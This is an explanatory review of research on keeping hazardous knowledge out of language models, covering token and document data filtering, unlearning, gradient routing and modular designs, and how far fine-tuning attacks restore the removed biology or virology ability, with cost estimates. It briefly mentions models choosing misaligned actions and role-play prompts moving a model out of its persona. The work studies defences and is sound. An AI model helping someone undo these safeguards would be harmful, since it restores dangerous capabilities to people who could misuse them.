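O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with biology by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A specific scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them usually cannot state it. Insulting somebody or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise information. A model can learn the necessary language from ordinary text, and a few examples in a prompt may be enough to elicit the behavior. Filtering should therefore work best on skills that depend on rare facts.

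To change a model's propensities, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on unfiltered data chose misaligned actions 45% of the time on one set of questions. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate, but adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well lowered it much further, to 9%. Those documents made up about 1% of the training data. Adding them is closer to shaping a persona than to removing a capability, so this method could complement a biology filter but not replace it.

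### The cost to legitimate biology

Filtering appears to do almost no harm to benchmark performance, but the benchmarks largely omit the subjects it is most likely to affect. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the hazardous material. The results suggest that a student revising for an exam would lose little, but they do not show how much a virologist would lose.

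A random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data included papers on the causes of Crohn's disease and on hepatitis B, a summary of research on lung transplant rejection, and an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics. Others had nothing to do with biology, such as a report on oil prices during the pandemic and a page about a cancelled basketball tournament. On one labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate on the real training data, but they expect that better classifiers could reduce it.

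EleutherAI concludes from the steady benchmark scores that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be right for a general-purpose open-weight model, because most users never ask about viral genetics and the weights can't be recalled after release. For a model meant to help with medical research, the loss of biology knowledge could outweigh the safety benefit, especially if the people most likely to misuse the model could afford to retrain it.

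Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for closed models. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which attackers can exploit if the weights are open. With a closed model, a company could use the same ability to help approved scientists by giving only trusted users a version connected to a database of sensitive papers. But the experiment behind this idea used questions that a single abstract could answer. Research often depends on connecting many papers, and a model that had never learned the subject might be much worse at that.

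## Filtering single tokens, and how recovery cost changes with model size

Filtering out whole documents removes harmless sentences along with the hazardous ones, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that look harmless overall. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

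GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents, which is one reason to expect that short passages matter.

### Dropped documents, masked tokens and removed tokens

Suppose a page about the history of a hospital contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. Rathi and Radford tested two finer methods, both of which keep the page but stop training the model to predict the medical words:

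$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid c_i)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a token, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the text before it, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Loss masking leaves *c*<sub>i</sub> unchanged, so "inserted the catheter" is still in the model's input when it learns to predict "before lunch", and the model may pick up some of the phrase's meaning. Token removal also replaces each medical token in *c*<sub>i</sub> with a placeholder. This keeps the phrase out of the input, but the model has to learn from text with gaps.

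Only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical words. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. When Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering consistently reduced the model's biology capability less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical capability.

### How the tokens get their labels

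Nobody had a large collection of text with each medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona feature. They took an existing Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Claude models described each feature and classified each description as medical or not, and 600 medical features remained after a quality check.

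A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature is active. This second step is meant to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less. It reads the text in both directions, because the words on either side of "virus" determine whether it is a medical or a computer security term. The classifier scored 0.894 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of tokens it flags that are in fact medical. A version of ModernBERT, the network in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, scored 0.812.

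### The effect before any attack

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a slowdown in training:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

The numerator is the compute used to train the filtered model, and *L* is that model's loss on medical text. The denominator is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

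The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than it looks because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend to models smaller than any in the series. Compute in a series like this one grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest.

Other tests gave similar results. The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media.

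Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, which tested some researchers' worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

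The researchers think the token-filtered model's task was easy because it only needed to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In a related test on small models, filtering made it harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore add a persona overlay to such a model, but perhaps not one that allows some medical topics and refuses others.

### Recovery compared with RMU

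An attacker can fine-tune on concentrated medical text instead of repeating the original training, so a large slowdown does not by itself mean that restoring a skill takes a lot of compute. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. They compared the filters with the unlearning method RMU.

At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens with document filtering as with RMU, 3 times as many with loss masking and 13 times as many with token removal. Before the attack, RMU had looked like the strongest method because its loss on medical text was about three times that of token removal. Most of that advantage disappeared within a few steps of the attack.

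Document filtering outperforms RMU by a much smaller margin than O'Brien and colleagues reported over earlier safeguards. But they tested answers to questions, and a model may learn how medical papers are written well before it learns much medicine.

As the models grew, the fine-tuning needed for recovery became a smaller share of pretraining compute, whichever method was used. The share fell fastest for RMU, so its disadvantage grew with size. The share fell for all methods partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of the total. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

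Glarou and Jaggi, who used the same medical setting, report absolute numbers that help separate these causes. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million |
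| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million |

Each model had about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the largest had nine times as much pretraining text as the smallest. For document filtering, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining tokens, from 0.006% to 0.0005%. Most of that drop came from the longer pretraining, since the number of fine-tuning tokens itself fell by only about a quarter.

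These results also make the thirteenfold advantage of token removal look less general. In the largest of these models, recovering the capability took only 1.5 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, even though Glarou and Jaggi had used a stricter token filter at that size than at the others. Their RMU models had an advantage, because they had already been through document filtering. But all the recovery budgets in the table are tiny, since even 0.23 million tokens is only about two novels' worth of text.

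### Viral proteins at five model sizes

Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery over a wider range of sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids. Each of their models trained on about 315 billion tokens.

The researchers tried four filters, each adding to what the previous one removed. The first removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of all sequences). The second extended this to viruses that infect any organism with complex cells (0.26%), and the third to all viruses (0.88%). The fourth also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resembled viral ones (4.8% in total).

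Removing all viral proteins reduced performance more in larger models, as in Rathi and Radford's experiment. It raised the average loss on viral sequences by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest, but changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008. In a harder test, predicting how mutations affect a viral protein, only the two largest models became significantly worse. Retroviruses, a single family, accounted for about three quarters of the measured increase in loss in the largest model.

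Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered models. They report the compute this took in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations. The table shows the results for the broadest filter, tested on a group of proteins that includes those of viruses that infect bacteria. The token counts and shares are calculated from the number of training steps.

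| Model size | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | at most 0.13 billion | under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

At the largest model size, recovery cost between $47 and $79. Recovery costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

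### Why the two trends differ

Maiwald and colleagues point out that the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. The growth is clear up to 650 million parameters, but the evidence is weaker beyond that because the ranges for the two largest models overlap when recovery is measured in tokens.

Larger models needed more tokens to recover, although the researchers had expected them to need fewer. The larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had left them further behind the unfiltered models, and this gap outweighed their faster learning.

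The amount of pretraining text probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The 3-billion-parameter model is 20 times the size of the 150-million-parameter one, but it needed only about two to five times as many tokens to recover. If Maiwald and colleagues had increased the pretraining text in proportion to model size, as Rathi and Radford did, the share would probably have fallen in their experiment too. This comparison is rough, because models with less pretraining would also have lost less from the filter.

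An attacker pays for the total computation, whatever share of pretraining it represents. That total rises with size even when the number of tokens stays the same, because a larger model needs more computation for every token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens. By this estimate, recovery after document filtering took about seven times as much compute in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model as in their smallest, although it needed fewer tokens. So attacking a larger model can take more compute in total but a smaller fraction of the compute used to train it.

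### Models a thousand times larger

Models a thousand times larger than the largest ones in these two studies would have 1.8 trillion and 3 trillion parameters. A simple way to extend the protein results is to assume that recovery cost keeps growing as a fixed power *b* of model size:

$$C(1000N) = C(N) \times 1000^{\,b}$$

The measurements give only a rough estimate of *b*. Depending on where the true costs lie within their ranges, *b* could be as low as 0.73 (comparing the two largest protein models) or as high as 1.47 (comparing the 150-million and 3-billion models). The low value would raise a cost of $47 to about $7,000, and the high value would raise a cost of $79 to about $2 million. One person might be able to afford $7,000, but $2 million would probably require an organisation. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, which adds further uncertainty.

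Rathi and Radford's trend has to be extended even further. If pretraining text grows in proportion to model size, a model a thousand times larger takes about a million times as much compute, and their series covers about a 900-fold range of compute. RMU will probably remain weaker than filtering, because it leaves the knowledge in the weights. But there is little basis for predicting the exact ratio at that scale or assuming that the slowdown will keep growing.

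Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### What slips through the filter

Any such extrapolation assumes that the labels will remain good enough for the model being trained. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly reversing some of their classifier's labels. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold to remove more text could compensate for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

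A filter with a constant error rate also lets through more hazardous text as the training data grows. Suppose a dangerous subject makes up 0.1% of the data and the filter misses 1% of it. If a model with 1.8 billion parameters is trained on 36 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, 360,000 hazardous tokens would get through. For a model a thousand times larger, with a thousand times as much data, the total would be 360 million, more than the roughly 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks. The leaked text would be more diluted and probably more repetitive than an attacker's dataset, but a larger model may need fewer examples.

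Better classifiers could offset this, but they need labels to train on. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. One encouraging result is that a token classifier trained on a much weaker classifier's labels outperformed that classifier, although the same approach failed for document classifiers.

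### Skills learned from permitted data

Even perfect labels would not help if a model could work out the missing skill from the remaining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether models can do this as an open question about filtering, along with how much innocuous data it would take and how the answer changes with scale.

The protein models provide some evidence that larger models make more use of related material. After the viral proteins were removed, also removing the non-viral proteins that resembled them made almost no difference to the smallest model. In the largest, it raised the loss on viral sequences by a further 0.086, half as much again as removing the viral proteins had. The largest model had evidently learned something about viruses from the similar proteins that the narrower filter left in.

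Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored part of a lost skill. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap between its predictions for viral proteins and those of the original unfiltered model, and 33% on a separate set of less closely related tests. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still trailed it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the task rather than recovering knowledge about viruses.

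However, models with 650 million parameters did not readily infer one virus family from another. When a filter removed only some families, performance fell on those families and stayed about the same on the rest. This suggests that skills based on specific data may be harder to infer than skills based on general principles, at least in models of this size.

Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Medicine and viral proteins are both broad domains, so the two trends may not apply to a narrow skill whose components also have many harmless uses.

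By autumn 2026, O'Brien no longer believed that a model would be little help to someone who could already find the relevant documents. AI agents were greatly speeding up his own experiments, even though he already knew how to program.

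## Putting a capability in parts that can be switched off

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data requires accurate labels and gives every user the same model. Architectural separation could ease both problems. Developers train the model on all the text but confine what it learns from the hazardous part to weights they can remove. One training run can then produce a version with the hazardous capability for trusted users and a version without it for everyone else.

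### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique behind this work. When a network trains on a passage, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error. These values form the gradient, which determines how far each weight moves. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask chosen for that passage. For a single weight, the simplest version is:

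$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the weight, *L*(*x*) is the error on passage *x*, η is the step size and *m*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is the mask. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. In the recipe example, the recipe pages would have a mask of 1 on the reserved weights and 0 on the others. The mask controls only which weights change, and the network still uses all its weights to predict the text.

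Cloud and colleagues tested this approach on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed words from those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When every such story was labelled, filtering the stories out of the training data was the most resistant to retraining. Routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU after adjusting for the general damage it caused. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering, both before and after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories, but it made the model worse at the other stories.

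Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something from labelled passages, they help to predict similar unlabelled passages. That lowers the error on those passages, so the other weights have less to learn from them. In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed any of these.

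They also trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 common virology words to a reserved region. Deleting the region raised the loss on ordinary web text more than the loss on hazardous biology papers, so they had to repair the model with a little ordinary training. They then retrained it on two examples from the biology papers. Its loss on biology papers was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text, so the method had separated some of the virology, but crudely.

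### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., December 2025) introduced an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer, it reserves a few neurons and a few attention heads, which move information between tokens. The developer sorts the training text into three groups. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved weights. The reserved weights are off while the model trains on text confidently labelled harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

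The earlier version also blocked the gradient from flowing back to other layers, which disrupted their training, and it let the hazardous text change some weights that weren't reserved for it. SGTM calculates the full gradient and then discards the unwanted weight changes.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM in two ways. They trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In the Wikipedia model, they reserved only 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer.

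### Hazardous text that the labels miss

In the Spanish test, the researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories got through. With SGTM, it improved much more slowly. The researchers measured the difference as leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

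In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. With the reserved weights removed, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

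In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, because a filter may need to become more accurate as models grow.

But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Dangerous virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so absorption might work less well there. The missed stories also all went into the group that trains the whole network, not the confidently harmless group. SGTM can therefore work despite missed examples as long as the developer has a clean sample of harmless text. In these two tests, that sample was 25% of the English stories and 10% of the Wikipedia text outside biology.

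The labelling errors in the Wikipedia test arose more naturally, because the labels applied to whole articles and many articles on other subjects contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, an ordinary model could have matched the SGTM model with 38% less compute than its full training run. The figure was 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general knowledge, it was about 5% for SGTM, whereas the filtered models did slightly better than the ordinary model because they spent more of their training on other subjects.

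### Recovery after Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Recovering the biology knowledge took seven times as much text after SGTM as after RMU, and the same amount as after strict filtering. SGTM's slightly worse general ability could explain part of this resistance, so the researchers also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in training, when their general ability matched SGTM's. In that comparison, SGTM resisted recovery about as well as the weak filter, although its biology knowledge came back faster at first. The researchers suspect SGTM had removed some of the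 knowledge only superficially.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two work at Anthropic.

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token separately. GRAM keeps one large core MLP in each layer and adds a much smaller one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever MLPs are on:

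$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

*E*<sub>core</sub> is the core MLP, *E*<sub>i</sub> is the small MLP for subject *i*, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that subject is on and 0 if it is off. Switching off virology means setting its *m*<sub>i</sub> to 0 in every layer, so the virology module adds nothing to the model's calculations. Deleting the module's weights has the same effect on the output, but nobody can undo the deletion by changing a setting.

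The type of text in each training batch determines which parts of the network learn from it. The table shows the settings for the main experiment on real subjects. The core includes the attention layers and everything else that all the subjects share.

| Training batch | Parts in use | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Core, plus one random module 20% of the time | All parts in use |
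| Virology text | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core 50% of the time |

In GRAM, ordinary text sometimes passes through a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. Virology text updates the core half the time, which makes the model better at virology when the module is on but also leaves some virology knowledge in the core. GRAM is therefore less strict than SGTM, in which labelled text never changes the unreserved weights.

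### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues score each version of a model by its compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. They then find the point at which the ordinary model was only as good as the version they are testing:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to match the tested model's loss}}{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to reach its own final loss}}$$

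Both numbers come from a smooth curve fitted to the ordinary model's losses. A ratio of 1 means the tested version is as good at the subject as the fully trained ordinary model.

One test of GRAM used Simple Stories, a collection of 2 million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics each had their own module in a small model with about 26 million parameters. In one version, the module for alien encounters stayed on and the other three were switched off, including the one for stories about a deadline or time limit. This version scored 0.99 on alien encounters, meaning it predicted those stories as well as the ordinary model did after 99% of its training. It scored 0.61 on deadline stories, while a separate model trained without any deadline stories scored 0.65.

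Without its deadline module, the GRAM version scored 0.61, meaning it predicted deadline stories as well as the ordinary model did about three fifths of the way through training. The filtered model scored slightly higher despite never having seen a deadline story, so the score doesn't mean that 61% of the topic was still there. Most of what a model needs to predict a children's story, such as grammar and common words, is the same for every topic.

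The difference in loss may also be small, because a model improves slowly late in training. For example, if the loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a compute ratio of 0.61 means a loss only about 5% higher.

This example also makes the method look slightly better than it does on average. Across all the removed topics and versions, GRAM scored 0.77 on average and filtering scored 0.78. Samples of the models' writing show the change more clearly. When a story began with a boy hearing a strange whirring sound outside his home, the model with the alien module wrote about a small, glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

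Roland and colleagues also varied how often restricted text updated the core. Removed topics scored 0.69 when it never did and 0.89 when it always did, while retained topics scored 0.88 and 1.04. A developer therefore has to choose between more thorough removal for the public and a more capable model for trusted users.

### Four restricted subjects in a larger model

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The ordinary text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language used as a stand-in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, or 0.25% of the total, and its own module of 49 million parameters.

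GRAM came close to matching data filtering on ordinary text, on the retained subjects and on the removed ones. With the virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology. Filtering needed five full training runs to produce five versions of the model, one with no restricted subject and one for each of the four restricted subjects. GRAM produced all five in a single run, with the same compute as training one ordinary model.

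To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each version on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, repeating the text up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. A smaller attack on the Simple Stories models gave a similar result, raising the score on removed topics to 0.86 for GRAM, 0.87 for filtering and 0.98 for MaxEnt.

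This was a weak attack. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their longest attacks on filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect an attack with much more data or compute to partly restore the removed subjects, even in a filtered model. Their result shows that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but not how much data or compute a full recovery would take.

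A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers trained a model on ordinary text only, froze it, and trained a small add-on, a low-rank adapter, for each restricted subject. This matched GRAM when one subject was on at a time but usually got worse when several adapters were on together, whereas GRAM's retained subjects did equally well with all four modules on. Four modules that work in any combination allow 16 versions of the model. A company that needs only one restricted version and one full version might prefer the adapter, since it requires fewer changes to pretraining.

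### Training with half the labels

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as ordinary text, so the shared weights learned restricted subjects from it. GRAM instead turned on the core and every module for this text and updated them all.

With the restricted subjects switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on them, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. It did slightly worse on ordinary text, scoring 0.96 to filtering's 0.99. Absorption could explain the difference, but the researchers did not test that directly. They also had to shrink the modules considerably for this experiment, so the same design may not suit both complete and incomplete labels.

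The missing labels were also easier to handle than a real classifier's mistakes. In GRAM, the unlabelled text was identified, but a developer usually doesn't know which hazardous documents a classifier has missed. Under the normal rules, GRAM would treat those documents as ordinary text and train the core on them, usually with every module off. To benefit from absorption, the developer would have to treat uncertain documents as unlabelled, as in SGTM, instead of assigning every document a category.

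### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. They compared versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell for GRAM, filtering and adapters, while results on ordinary text and virology stayed close to the ordinary model's.

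Their explanation is that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model learns more that is specific to each subject, so it loses more when that subject is missing. Maiwald and colleagues saw a similar pattern with viral proteins.

Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the design of the test partly explains this. The attack always used about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which was about 20% of the text on each subject in the full training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The result therefore shows that a fixed amount of text restores less of what a larger model is missing, but it doesn't show how the amount of fine-tuning needed for full recovery changes with size.

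The largest GRAM model is also hard to compare with the rest. It did better on virology than the trend predicted, probably because the researchers had changed how they combined gradients from different batches. The old procedure had weakened the modules' training, so they had shown the model more restricted text to compensate, and they kept that extra text after the change. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. The trend is still promising, but 5 billion parameters is far below the size of today's leading models.

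### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and SGTM have to be in place from the start of training, so they can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method for finished models called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

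REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses much more often than ordinary text does. It adds copies of these experts to the model and weakens the originals. It then trains the model on both kinds of text. Ordinary text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies. Hazardous text can update only the copies, though in four of the six experiments the researchers kept the copies fixed. Finally, REX removes the copies and applies RMU to what is left.

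REX was tested on three open-weight models with the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
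| The same, fine-tuned with the experts put back, then removed again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Removing the special experts lowered the score, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 left its score almost unchanged. But in every model, removing the special experts accounted for less than half of the total fall, and RMU accounted for the rest.

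The fine-tuning in the table used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science material. When the researchers put the experts back for this training, the router could send related text to them, and much of what the model relearned disappeared when the researchers removed them again. A developer can use this procedure before release, but someone who downloads the public model can't because they don't have the experts.

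Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final public model again. In the closest test, they fine-tuned a model that had already lost its experts. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on harmless data raised its score from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score after removing the experts without RMU. The same happened in Intern-S2, which suggests that the training undid the RMU step. In Gemma 4, some of RMU's effect remained. An attacker would probably do better by training on text about the hazardous subject, which none of these runs used.

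REX is a weaker form of removal than training a model with separate modules from the start, because it leaves a good deal of hazardous knowledge in the original experts and in the shared parts of the network, which it doesn't retrain. However, it beats RMU alone after the same fine-tuning in all three models and both subjects.

It also removes some legitimate biology. Before fine-tuning, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 77.2% on a general knowledge test, while the original scored 82.4%. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score across the three models. The public version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects, while a version treated only with RMU scored 85.8%.

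### Who holds the full model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the restricted module and turn it on for approved customers. A virologist might get the virology module but not the cybersecurity one. For customers without approval, the module stays off whatever they type. A role-play prompt may still move the model out of its Assistant persona, or later training may accidentally make the Assistant hostile, but in either case the model can't use a module that the company's software has left out of the calculation.

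Putting a capability in a separate module lets the company decide who gets access to it. The company can check who a customer is and what they need before the conversation begins, whereas a model with a persona overlay has to classify requests as legitimate or not from the conversation. Approved customers still get a model with the capability, so the company needs refusals and monitoring for that version. A criminal who takes over an approved account would get the module too.

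Separate modules also hinder legitimate research less than filtering does. O'Brien and colleagues suggested connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users. With a module, those users would instead get a model that had learned the subject during training, though how well depends on the method. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, with its reserved weights still in place, was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. A looser version of SGTM reduced this figure to 30%, but it left more biology in the model after the reserved weights were removed. An ordinary model could then match it with 88% less compute, instead of 99% less. GRAM's model learned its subject much better, with a virology score of 0.98.

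A developer that publishes the weights has to delete the module, because anyone with the file could switch a disabled module back on. After deletion, the open model should be about as hard to retrain as a model trained on filtered data. Deletion protects better than activation capping because the module is missing no matter who runs the model. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to hazardous information in the prompt.

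A company might want to offer the full model to approved customers and publish a version without the hazardous module. It would then have to guard the module very carefully. In the 800-million-parameter model, the virology module is only about 6% of the size of the ordinary model, and if it leaked, anyone could add it to the published core and restore the skill without any training. Training the open model separately would reduce this risk, but the company would lose some of the savings that make modules attractive.

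Roland and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so it is also uncertain how well the separation survives post-training. They say that training a model to follow instructions could strengthen or weaken the separation. The REX results suggest that a developer should keep the restricted parts in place during this training and remove them at the end.

### Prediction loss in place of hazard tests

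Nearly all the evidence for GRAM and SGTM comes from prediction loss, not tests of hazardous knowledge. This is reasonable for small models because most of them would score close to chance on WMDP even with the hazardous subject included, so the test couldn't detect any removal. Loss can reveal small differences, and Roland and colleagues cite research in which loss predicted performance on other tasks well.

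A few very badly predicted words could raise the average loss even if most of the model's knowledge of the subject remained. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that the loss had risen across many biology words. Roland and colleagues examined single sentences on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and found the largest increases on specialist terms such as "fission" and little change on ordinary words. Their evidence is weaker because they chose the sentences as illustrations.

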